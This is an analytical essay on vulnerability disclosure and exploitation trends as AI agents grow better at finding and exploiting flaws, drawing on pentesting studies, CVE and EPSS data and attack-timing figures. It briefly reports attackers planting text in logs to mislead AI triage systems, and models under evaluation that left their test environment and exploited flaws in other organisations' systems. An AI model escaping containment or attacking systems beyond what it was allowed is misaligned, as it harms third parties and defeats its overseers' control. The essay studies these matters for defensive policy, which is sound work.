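Advice about method seems to matter less as models improve. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed attempts and attributed 42% to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning, such as forgetting a password found earlier. Giving PentestGPT the tool instructions it lacked raised its success rate on web challenges from 27% to 38%. Replacing its model, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-5 raised the rate to 42% without the added instructions.

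Peng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The knowledge bases that helped added four points to CTFSOLVER's score and six to XBow-Comp's. Replacing the DeepSeek model in both systems with Claude Opus 4.6 added 18 and 22 points, respectively. Both systems did worse with GPT-5.2, though, which tended to give up early in XBow-Comp.

Training on published exploits is another way to help a weak model, but the one test of it had mixed results. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on more than 4,500 CVEs and their public exploits, which a stronger model had rewritten. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 6.6 to 9.4 out of 26 on flaws that let an attacker run code, but fell from 13.5 to 10.2 on flaws that expose files outside the intended folder.

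Facts about a specific flaw, by contrast, help stronger models more. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did equally well when given only descriptions, but adding the patch and source files helped DeepSeek-R1 twice as much as GPT-4o. Given the same 18 Firefox patches, Opus 4.5 wrote two proofs of concept and Mythos Preview wrote 14. A model like Mythos Preview can use a patch as a practical starting point for an attack, where once only a specialist could.

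This trend can't continue forever, because a model that finds a flaw unaided gains nothing from a description of it. The cohttp episode suggests that models already need only a small hint to find some flaws. The uplift from a record or a patch may therefore rise and then fall, as the earlier calculation suggested. It will probably fall sooner for a small web library than for the Windows kernel.

The experiments do not yet show where today's best models are on that curve. Most comparisons with and without a description used models from 2025 or earlier, and the much stronger model in Anthropic's test received the patch every time. A better experiment would give one current model the same flaws with no information, then with the record, the patch, a proof of concept and a working exploit. The model's success rate and costs at each stage would show how much each kind of publication adds.

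## How much do defenders gain from the same knowledge?

Defenders can read everything the researchers gave their agents. In the formula for the number of attacks, the defenders' gain appears as a larger share of patched systems (θ) or a smaller share with the vulnerable feature switched on (n). Few researchers have measured either share directly. Most have measured a single step between a public document and a protected machine, such as how many updates a project accepts or how many attack techniques a product has alarms for.

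### From a record to an affected machine

A CVE record helps only people who can connect it to software they run. Scanners and update tools do this without exploit code, by comparing a software inventory with the affected versions in the record. Some monitor the outside components in a software project and propose an update when one is found to be vulnerable. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by researchers at NIST, cites a study in which projects accepted 65% of these automated security updates and only 3% broke the build.

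The comparison works only if the record lists the affected products in machine-readable form, and NIST now adds this and other details only to priority records. In 2025 NIST completed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year. Even so, Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

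NIST then moved every waiting record from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to records that arrive with one, so the only score may now come from the company that made the flawed product. Users can email NIST to request that it complete a particular record, but they first have to notice that the record matters.

The gaps affect some defenders more than others. Tenable, which sells a vulnerability scanner, says it relies on its own database for scores and checks, not on the NVD. Its customers may hardly notice the change, while people who use free tools built on NVD data will miss flaws. Incomplete records may slow some attackers too, since the models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote better exploits with NVD data. But defenders need the records for everything on their network, while an attacker can choose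 a flaw whose record is complete.

The CVE programme, which MITRE runs with US government money, nearly lost its funding in 2025. O'Flaherty (2026) recalls in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that many experts criticised it as a single point of failure even after a last-minute reprieve. CISA extended MITRE's contract by 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. In September 2025 CISA promised to move the programme from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". It opposed privatisation, arguing that a private owner would have conflicts of interest.

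A year later CISA published a framework for this. Its proposed measures include the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often issuers have to correct records, but Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that it sets no targets or deadlines. The experts in Starks (2026), *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, were sceptical because CISA had not released baseline figures or dealt with software identifiers. Without a baseline, nobody outside CISA can tell whether the records are improving, and if two databases use different names for one product, a scanner may not match them.

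Even simple facts in the records can be wrong. MITRE has admitted that 87% of the CVE records it issued recently give the wrong time of publication, and it intends to replace the ageing system that causes the errors in 2027 (Gooding, 2026). A wrong date hardly affects an administrator looking for vulnerable machines, but it can mislead a researcher who counts the days from publication to attack. A draft quality framework from the CVE Program's *CVE DQAF* working group makes the general point that a record is "only good or bad relative to someone's use of it".

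Congress may give the programme a firmer legal basis. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role into the 2027 defence bill. Officials warned in August that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

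### Choosing what to fix first

An organisation that knows all its flaws still has to decide which to fix first. Severity scores have become less useful for this because a larger share of flaws is now rated critical or high. Lbath and colleagues found that the share was 56% of scored records from July to October 2026, up from 46% in 2025. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected machine is and the likely damage to the business.

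A rough calculation shows how much defenders could gain from knowing which flaws attackers exploit. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws and time to fix 100, and attackers use 37 of them, which matches the share in Kenna Security's data from 2017 to 2020. If staff pick flaws at random, they fix about four of the 37. If they pick at random from the 560 rated critical or high, they fix six or seven, even if all 37 are among those. With a complete list of exploited flaws, they could fix all 37 and have time for 63 others.

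CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is the best-known public attempt at such a list. On 20 November 2026, CISA added four flaws and gave federal agencies three days to deal with them, according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. Three had severity scores of 9.8, but the fourth, in SAP's portal software, scored only 6.5, so a team that worked through flaws in order of severity would have reached it late. The deadline binds only federal agencies, and CISA can list a flaw only after attackers have used it.

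The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to give earlier warning by forecasting how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. The forecasts draw on the flaw's age, its vendor, the type of weakness, the number of references to the flaw, whether exploit code exists, and data from partner companies. *FORGE* cites studies in which EPSS scores were often low or missing when a serious flaw entered CISA's catalogue. EPSS also doesn't test whether exploit code works, so the fake proofs of concept that now accompany prominent flaws could inflate some scores.

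Public exploit code therefore helps even defenders who never run it, because EPSS uses its release to predict attacks. If researchers published less code, the forecast would lose one of its main inputs. But where publishing the code causes the attacks, the forecast only helps defenders respond to a danger that publication created.

*FORGE* tests whether EPSS predicts how exploitable a flaw is. Its agents build a small application around the real vulnerable package and then attack it. They triggered 409 of 603 known flaws (68%) at an average of $1.50 each, and in 33 cases they took complete control of the application. The success rate was almost the same whether EPSS rated a flaw as very unlikely or fairly likely to attract attacks, and severity scores predicted success no better.

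EPSS forecasts which flaws attackers will choose, while *FORGE* measures which ones an agent can exploit under favourable conditions. Human attackers have ignored most exploitable flaws, so the two can differ a lot without EPSS being wrong. If cheap agents make many more flaws worth attacking, a forecast based on past attackers' choices may become less reliable.

### Proofs of concept as tests

A maintainer who receives a report must first check whether the flaw is real. Lbath and colleagues collected figures showing that only about 5% of reports to curl, a widely used download tool, proved valid in 2025, compared with 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. A working proof of concept usually settles the question quickly. Two bug bounty programmes now require proof with every report, though nobody has measured the effect.

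An agent can also produce the proof itself. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that receives the suspected type of flaw, its location in the source code, the code itself and a running copy of the application. Using GPT-4o, the system exploited 12 (30%) of the 40 critical web flaws in *CVE-Bench* in at least one of five runs, but only four (10%) when given only the running application. A single agent with the same information as the full system exploited seven.

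For 11 of the 12 exploited flaws, *AXE* wrote instructions that Sajadi and colleagues could use to repeat the attack in a fresh environment and check whether it had worked. One of these flaws was in a WordPress plugin. NIST had not yet completed the flaw's NVD record, which included little more than the fact that an attacker could gain extra privileges. The agents' report identified the vulnerable code and gave the developer a test to repeat after the fix.

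A maintainer learns much less from a failure, because all 28 flaws that *AXE* could not exploit were real. In 15 of the 25 failures that the researchers analysed, the agents misunderstood what the flaw allowed, sometimes because they took its CWE category too literally. So maintainers can use *AXE* to prioritise confirmed reports, but not to dismiss the rest. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably confirm more.

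These results weaken the case for publishing a proof of concept to help the maintainer. The finder can send it privately, and *AXE* had no public exploit or advisory to work from. Publication is more useful to people outside that exchange, such as an administrator checking an installed fix or a researcher who doubts that the fix is complete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. A poor fix may even block the published attack without correcting the underlying mistake.

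### From a technique to an alarm

An ATT&CK entry provides protection when someone turns it into a detection rule, which searches a computer's logs for traces of the technique. Security companies tag each rule with the techniques it is meant to catch, then advertise the share of ATT&CK that their rules cover. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud, Inam and colleagues that its clients read 90% coverage as "90% secure" (*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*).

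Virkud and colleagues examined the October 2022 rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. Each covered 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques. Coverage fell to about a quarter without the low- and medium-risk rules, which busy analysts are less likely to act on. The public Sigma collection covered 79%, but its volunteer contributors may not all check their rules to the same standard.

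Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, usually for good reasons. Some happen outside the customer's network, such as gathering information before an attack. Others look so much like ordinary work that a rule would produce constant false alarms. A vendor that aimed for complete coverage could therefore end up with a worse product.

Products also apply the labels differently. The researchers found 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a known flaw, for which at least two of the products had rules. The labels matched perfectly for only one of these threats, and for 19 of them no two products shared even one technique. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of an address look-up tool, but Elastic labelled the behaviour as controlling a machine and Splunk labelled it as stealing data. An analyst could draw different conclusions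 about the attacker's aim from the same log entry, depending on the product.

The comparison covered rules and labels, so it can't show how many attacks each product would catch. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) comes closer because it analyses tests of products against simulated attacks. Products' visibility into a given technique varied widely between tests. An attacker can carry out the same technique in very different ways, and a rule for one may miss the others. The paper concludes that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring detection. The two studies suggest that ATT&CK coverage predicts detection poorly.

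Coverage can also shrink while a technique still counts as covered. Maintainers add exceptions to rules to stop false alarms, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist in public rule collections. If a technique has only one rule, each exception leaves a gap that no other rule covers.

The ATT&CK catalogue is more useful for showing defenders what work remains. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies 42 techniques that healthcare organisations should prioritise detecting. Twelve had a public Sigma rule that a hospital could use immediately, and the other 30 needed one. Publishing ATT&CK lets a hospital find that gap, but someone still has to write and maintain the missing rules.

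### Many fixes wait for someone with time

Lbath and colleagues compared how many reported flaws owners had fixed under different programmes. Some finders check and select the flaws they report, while others send reports in bulk.

| How reports reach the owner | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the owner's own testing | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Curated reports | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
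| Curated reports | Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| Curated reports | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports | syzbot, an automated Linux tester, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Bulk reports | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Bulk reports | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| Bulk reports | XBOW, on the HackerOne platform | 1,060 | 12% |

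Owners fixed 58% to 94% of curated reports but 5% to 26% of bulk ones. The programmes' findings also differ in severity and validity, so the way reports are sent can't explain the whole difference. Most of the counts also include recent reports that owners have had little time to act on. But syzbot's figure covers 2019 to 2023 and allows 90 days for each report, so the problem is older than the recent surge in AI-found flaws.

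The low rates don't seem to come from missing information, since a bulk report already gives the maintainer details that the public doesn't have. Maintainers lack time to check the report, write a fix and test it. Better reports solve only part of this problem. By October 2026, the curl project's maintainer no longer complained mainly about invalid reports and described a high volume of good ones, each of which needs attention.

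Maintainers do respond when a finder does some of that work. They had fixed only 24% of the flaws that Patch the Planet reported, but they merged 69% of the patches it offered. The programme may have written patches for the easier flaws, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Three vendors that scanned their own code with AI also released many times more fixes than before. Lbath and colleagues therefore advise finders to attach a proposed fix to every confirmed report, and funders to pay for reviews and patches before paying for more discoveries.

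Users have a similar backlog. Organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, according to a Verizon figure that Lbath and colleagues cite. That presumably excludes flaws an organisation had patched on most but not all of its machines. We would also need a matching rate for other flaws to tell whether a warning about exploitation speeds up repair. But if organisations leave so many flaws unfixed when attackers are known to be using them, a longer explanation of how an attack works is unlikely to get many more fixed.

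Publishing more detail about flaws that have a patch helps defenders less when their staff are already installing patches as fast as they can, because releasing exploit code can't speed them up. It may still persuade a manager to provide more staff, but attackers can use the code while the manager decides.

Automatic updates help users without telling them anything more. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines cited by Lbath and colleagues, silent updates took 27 days to patch half the machines, while manual updates took 41. An overloaded team usually gains more from information that reduces its work, such as a list of exploited flaws, than from information about how an attack works. The first kind also helps attackers less.

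### When there is no patch to install

Supporters of publication can reasonably reply that some defenders can't patch right away. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval to update a scanner, and a factory may have to wait months before it can stop a machine. These defenders need to know which feature to switch off, which connections to block and what an attack looks like in their logs, and a one-line record often doesn't include that information.

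Detection rules also ease the shortage of staff, because one person can write a rule that thousands of organisations can copy. *FORGE* comes closest to testing McKee's claim that a language model can quickly turn a proof of concept into such rules. After each successful attack, one of its agents reads the recorded activity and writes rules for Sigma and for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic.

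If exploit details matter for detection, attacks that go further should produce better detection rules. The developers measured how many of the specifics in a rule, such as commands and file paths, appeared in the recorded activity. Per recorded event, rules from attacks that achieved something scored 0.307, while rules from attacks that only triggered the flaw scored 0.175. The difference was barely statistically significant.

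This is weak support for publishing working exploits. Attacks that only triggered the flaw produced 2.4 times as many recorded events as working exploits, so dividing by the number of events lowers their scores. Without that division, the scores did not differ significantly. The developers tested the Snort rules on 1,000 harmless web requests, and 93.4% of the rules raised no false alarm. They did not test whether the rules catch real attacks, so a rule that never fires would have passed.

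Even when defenders need the details of an attack, those details don't always have to be public. The hosting companies that prepared for React2Shell before its disclosure could protect their customers without telling them anything. A business that ran its own server had no such help until disclosure, and volunteers who write Sigma rules don't get Microsoft's early warnings. Public write-ups help these defenders most, and a write-up can often help them by describing the traces an attack leaves, without including code that carries it out.

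Detection still takes staff time after someone has written a detection rule, because each alert has to reach a person who can act on it. AI might take over some of that work. One vendor reports that 80% of its AI system's alerts over 120 days were correct, but in a separate test, AI triage missed at least 40.4% of the alerts about real attacks in one scenario. Attackers can also plant text in the logs that such a system reads, and researchers have misled a model this way.

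## Are attacks coming sooner after publication?

Knowledge of a flaw helps defenders only if they can act on it before attackers do. Several security companies report that the time defenders have to do so has almost disappeared, which would leave little reason to hold back a write-up or an exploit once the fix is out. Lbath and colleagues checked the public records and found no such change.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time from a flaw's patch to the first known attack on it. Lbath and colleagues cite Mandiant averages of 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of minus one day for 2024 and an estimated minus seven for 2025, meaning attacks began on average a week before the patch. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from the CVE record to the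 day CISA listed the flaw as exploited, and found a median of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

Other groups have their own figures. IT Brief New Zealand reports figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks first attacks. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses CISA's catalogue, and Garrity's (2026) *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* uses VulnCheck's larger one.

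| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, in Help Net Security | Patch | First known attack | Mean of −1 day in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock, in IT Brief New Zealand | Public disclosure | First detected attack | Mean of almost two months in 2024, 21.5 days in 2025, −8 hours by July 2026 |
| Rapid7 | CVE record | CISA listing | Median down from 8.5 to 5 days in 2025, mean down from 61 to 28.5 |
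| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing, if within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
| Garrity | CVE record | First evidence of attack | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |

For 2025 alone, the averages run from minus seven to 28.5 days and the medians from five days or less to 120.

### How an average falls below zero

Mandiant's mean of minus seven days could occur even if most attacks came after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year. They start on four of them 60, 40, 20 and 10 days before the patch, and on the other six 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 25 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus two days.

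If investigators then discovered that the earliest attack began 60 days sooner than they had thought, the mean would drop to minus 13, even though nobody had reacted faster to a patch. If attackers had instead exploited all six patched flaws in half the time, the mean would have dropped only to minus 10. A single well-hidden zero-day can therefore lower the average more than a general speed-up can.

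People often read more into the number than this. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a Mandiant post, takes it to mean that flaws are "often exploited a week before a patch even exists". IT Brief New Zealand infers from the Zero Day Clock's negative mean that most of the flaws the Clock tracks are zero-days. The Clock does put that share above 80%, but a negative mean isn't enough to show it, since four zero-days out of ten flaws made the mean negative in the example.

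In an earlier analysis, Mandiant defined a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Such an attack can't be a response to the patch or to anything researchers released alongside it, though it can be a response to full disclosure, if someone posted the details before there was a fix. Mandiant's average thus combines how long zero-days stay hidden with how quickly attackers react to patches, and only the reaction time matters for deciding what to publish after a fix.

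A rise in zero-days doesn't explain the fall either. According to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*, Google counted 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024, and its figures for 2025 imply about 90. Attackers may have kept their zero-days hidden for longer or exploited patched flaws faster, but the average alone doesn't show which.

### Which flaws are in the sample

Mandiant (2026) bases its annual report's figures on its own investigations of targeted attacks, so its sample leans towards capable attackers. The three flaws it saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days, in server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw, ToolShell in SharePoint, before the patches of late July, and three more did so afterwards. A measure based only on the first attack would count ToolShell as a zero-day and leave out the three later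 groups, which are the ones that a patch or a published exploit could have helped.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows when the first evidence of attack appeared relative to the CVE record. VulnCheck counts any flaw for which someone has reported an attack. A third of the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins.

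| First evidence of attack | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the record or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years after | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

People usually quote the top row. The share was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so it rose in 2025 and then fell back. Lbath and colleagues found a similar range of 24% to 30% a year in CISA's catalogue, with no trend.

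An attacker who turns a new patch or record into an exploit within days would show up in the second row. VulnCheck found almost as many of these flaws in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Two things other than faster attacks could explain the rise. One is that there were more flaws to attack, since the number of new records rose by 45% from one half-year to the next. The other is that records may be coming out sooner. VulnCheck has been issuing more of them itself so that defenders hear of flaws earlier, and a flaw moves from the first row to the second if its record appears two days before an attack rather than two days after. The two rows together grew only from 168 per half-year to 191. Garrity's comparison, which groups flaws by when their records came out, gives roughly 200 attacked within 31 days, in line with half-year figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

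The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days could also come from the growth in records, even if attackers are no faster. Suppose they exploit 1% of flaws a month after publication and another 1% after three years. While publication is steady, the average age of newly attacked flaws is 18.5 months. If publication doubles this year, there are twice as many month-old flaws among them but no more three-year-old ones, so the average falls to under 13 months.

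These counts bear on the dispute between Google's Project Zero and Anthropic over withholding details after a patch. Of the 379 flaws that attackers first exploited after the record came out, 304 (80%) showed no sign of attack in the first month. So Silvanovich's working assumption of no time between patch and exploit doesn't fit most exploited flaws, though some attacks may have gone undetected. It may still hold for the flaws that matter most, because the count gives an obscure plugin the same weight as SharePoint.

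### What CISA's catalogue can and can't show

Rapid7 and Lbath and colleagues used the same catalogue, but only Rapid7 found attacks speeding up. This is probably in large part because Lbath and colleagues left out flaws that CISA listed more than 90 days after their records. Rapid7's data must include some flaws listed much later than that, since its average was 61 days and its median only 8.5. If CISA listed fewer such flaws in 2025, Rapid7's figures would fall even if attacks on new flaws came no sooner. Rapid7's median of five days for 2025 is within the range that Lbath and colleagues found for every year.

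The limit also makes the years comparable. Without it, recent flaws always look as if attackers reached them quickly, because a flaw published in June can't yet have had its first attack 200 days later. Lbath and colleagues gave every record the same 90 days and stopped at mid-July 2026. The Zero Day Clock's figure of minus eight hours may have this problem if the project groups flaws by year of disclosure.

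But CISA needs time to confirm an attack before it lists a flaw. Suppose that takes two days, and attackers who used to start a day after the record was published now start within the hour. The median would fall from three days to about two, too small a change to notice. The steady medians are good evidence that attacks aren't coming weeks sooner, but they can't reliably show whether the delay has shrunk from days to hours, as we would expect from how quickly agents write exploits in laboratory tests.

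CISA's catalogue also leaves out many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs decoy machines with real vulnerable software, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against them. Only 12 of the 61 were in the catalogue.

Public exploit code did not come sooner in 2026 either. Lbath and colleagues searched Exploit-DB, Metasploit and GitHub and found that the first code appeared a median of five days after a flaw's record was published, compared with one to two days from 2020 to 2025. This is a noisy measure. VulnCheck attributes much of the growth in public exploits in 2025 to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. People may now be generating code, weeks late, for minor flaws that would previously have had none, which would raise the median. Attackers also don't always need public code. VulnCheck found that about a third of the flaws behind ransomware attacks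 in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

### Google's figures for 2026

On 30 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own count in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. The number Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in those eight months.

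Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11. If the totals include zero-days, attacks on other flaws (N-days) grew from roughly three a month to six or seven, which is more than half of the increase. Google's researchers, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*, also attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning known high-risk flaws into attacks, "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

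The researchers suggest that attackers may be using language models to analyse patches, announcements and proofs of concept, but the monthly counts of exploited flaws can't confirm this. Monthly CVE disclosures more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, which gave attackers far more flaws to choose from. The counts also don't measure how soon after publication each flaw was exploited.

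Exploitation has become rarer relative to the number of vulnerability records. Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. VulnCheck's figure is 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Google's percentage is lower partly because it covers only flaws from 2026, while VulnCheck divides all newly exploited flaws, however old, by the number of new records. Both percentages may rise as attackers exploit more of this year's flaws. Neither is a reason for users to relax, because their risk depends on how many flaws are attacked in the software they run.

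Attackers don't seem to prefer the flaws that AI finds, even though Google judges those flaws to be more serious. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. But of the 1,061 AI-found flaws Garrity checked, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general.

### Individual cases

React2Shell was attacked quickly, but not unusually so by the measure that Lbath and colleagues use. CISA listed it on 5 December 2025, two days after its record was published, which is at the quick end of a range that hasn't changed since 2022. In 2021, CISA listed Log4Shell on the same day its record was published.

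Attackers took a little longer to exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Hacktron AI, an automated research agent, found the flaw, and it became public in early February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within seven. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 13 February. Google's account doesn't indicate that the attackers used AI, and human attackers were exploiting flaws within four days of publication long before capable agents existed.

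A catalogue can miss attacks altogether, as CISA's did with two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. VulnCheck watched attackers use the flaws to get into its decoy machines, harvest passwords and keys (probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's), and try to move to other machines. CISA had listed neither flaw when VulnCheck published its report in July 2026, so no figure based on CISA's catalogue included these attacks. The report doesn't date the attacks, so they can't show whether attacks are coming sooner after publication.

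In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. Lbath and colleagues cite this as a problem for coordinated disclosure, and it gives developers who expect embargoes to fail another example.

### Attackers who use AI

Mandiant's average had turned negative before AI played much part in attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most still came from human and systemic failures. The average's steepest fall, from 63 days to five, was over by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so something else must have caused it.

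Clearer cases of AI use have since appeared. On 11 May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported on attackers' growing use of AI to find flaws and write exploits. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The Next Web reports that the attacker was a criminal group with a record of mass exploitation, and that the flaw was a logic error that looked correct to ordinary scanners. Google worked with the vendor on disclosure and doesn't believe the group used Google's Gemini model. The Next Web writes that Google's discovery prevented the planned mass attack, but Google says only that it "may have" done so.

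Withholding records, patches or exploit code for that flaw could not have stopped the group, because none existed. More general knowledge about vulnerabilities might have helped it. The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* notes that Google's report also highlights "wooyun-legacy", a plugin that lets Anthropic's Claude query a published collection of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases. It is unclear how much such a collection adds to what the model already knows, and experiments with knowledge bases have given mixed results.

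In the 2026 campaign against PaperCut, one attacker's agents developed and ran exploits for newly disclosed flaws, which is closer to what critics of publication fear. Lbath and colleagues also cite a September 2026 Gambit Security report that agents broke into hundreds of online retailers at a cost of $25 per target. At that price, an attacker can afford to target shops that would not have been worth a skilled person's time.

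Agents have attacked real systems without a human attacker directing them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and, over days to weeks, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems. The evaluation group METR and one of the victims, Hugging Face, independently confirmed this. So agents can find and exploit flaws outside prepared benchmarks. Still, Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to agents.

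### Why the medians haven't moved

Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using agents at scale, or may be using them in ways that the catalogues don't record.

There is some evidence that defenders have kept up. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The Chrome team got faster, from 50 days in the early 2020s to between 36 and 45 in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative's latest quarter was the slowest on record, at 148 days, but it includes only 28 fixed flaws. These medians leave out the many bulk-reported flaws that never get fixed.

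However, this explanation would account better for why users haven't come to more harm than for the timing of attacks. A vendor that still takes 100 days to write a fix does nothing to delay an attacker who can build an exploit an hour after the fix appears. If many attackers had agents that good and used them, first attacks should have come sooner after publication, whatever defenders did. The timing therefore fits better with limited or unseen use of agents by attackers.

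The best human attackers may also have already been fast on the flaws they cared about, leaving agents little time to save there. The effect of agents would then appear as attacks on flaws that people used to ignore. Google's growing count of exploited N-days and the campaign against online retailers both fit this explanation, but an increase in the number of published flaws could also explain Google's count.

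Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers would need to know the hour, not just the day, when the patch, the vulnerability record, the first working exploit and the first attack appeared, and they would need to count zero-days separately. They would also need to collect attacks from the same set of decoy machines for several years, because a company that adds sensors will see attacks sooner even if attackers don't change. Investigators would have to record whether an agent carried out an intrusion, which few reports do now. They can sometimes tell from seized servers or an AI company's logs.

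The most useful comparison would be among flaws that have a patch but no public exploit code. If attackers are using agents to build exploits from patches, they should begin to exploit more of these flaws, and within days. If most early attacks still target flaws with published exploit code, then attackers still rely on that code, either because their agents can't build the exploits or because they haven't asked the agents to.

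## Can exploit knowledge be kept from attackers?

Withholding an exploit protects users only while attackers can't get the same knowledge another way. They may find the flaw themselves, work it out from the fix, get it from someone trusted with it, or run an AI model that can build the attack. All four happened in 2026. But none happens every time, so secrecy may still last long enough to be useful.

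### How often two people find the same flaw

Lbath and colleagues cite the best-known figure for rediscovery, which comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws behind a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits had since become public. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. At that rate, the chance that outsiders find and disclose a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is only about 1.4%.

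Herr, Schneier and Morris reported much higher figures in *Taking Stock* the same year. They examined records of more than 4,300 flaws, including many in browsers and Android, and found that between 15% and 20% had more than one independent finder within a year. Of the Android flaws, 20% had a second finder within 90 days, about 14 times the risk that RAND's figure implies.

The estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. RAND's method misses anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, and its exploits may have relied on unusually obscure flaws. The other study covered software that bounty hunters were all searching at once. The figure for a product that attracts few researchers is probably closer to RAND's, while the figure for a popular browser is probably closer to the higher estimate.

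Both studies predate capable AI agents. Bagnall estimates that Samba now receives maybe a third of its valid security bugs more than once. That is higher than either study's figure, but it is one developer's impression and has no stated time period. He added that the invalid reports all seem to be "invalid in their own ways". If the duplicates came only from models repeating one another's mistakes, the invalid reports should match too. Instead, different people's tools seem to find the same real flaws.

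More people are also looking for flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. Only 43% of the records include a finder's name. The number of records with a named finder also roughly doubled, so the number of finders per flaw rose by only about a quarter. Rediscovery may therefore have risen less than the number of newcomers suggests, except in popular projects that many people search.

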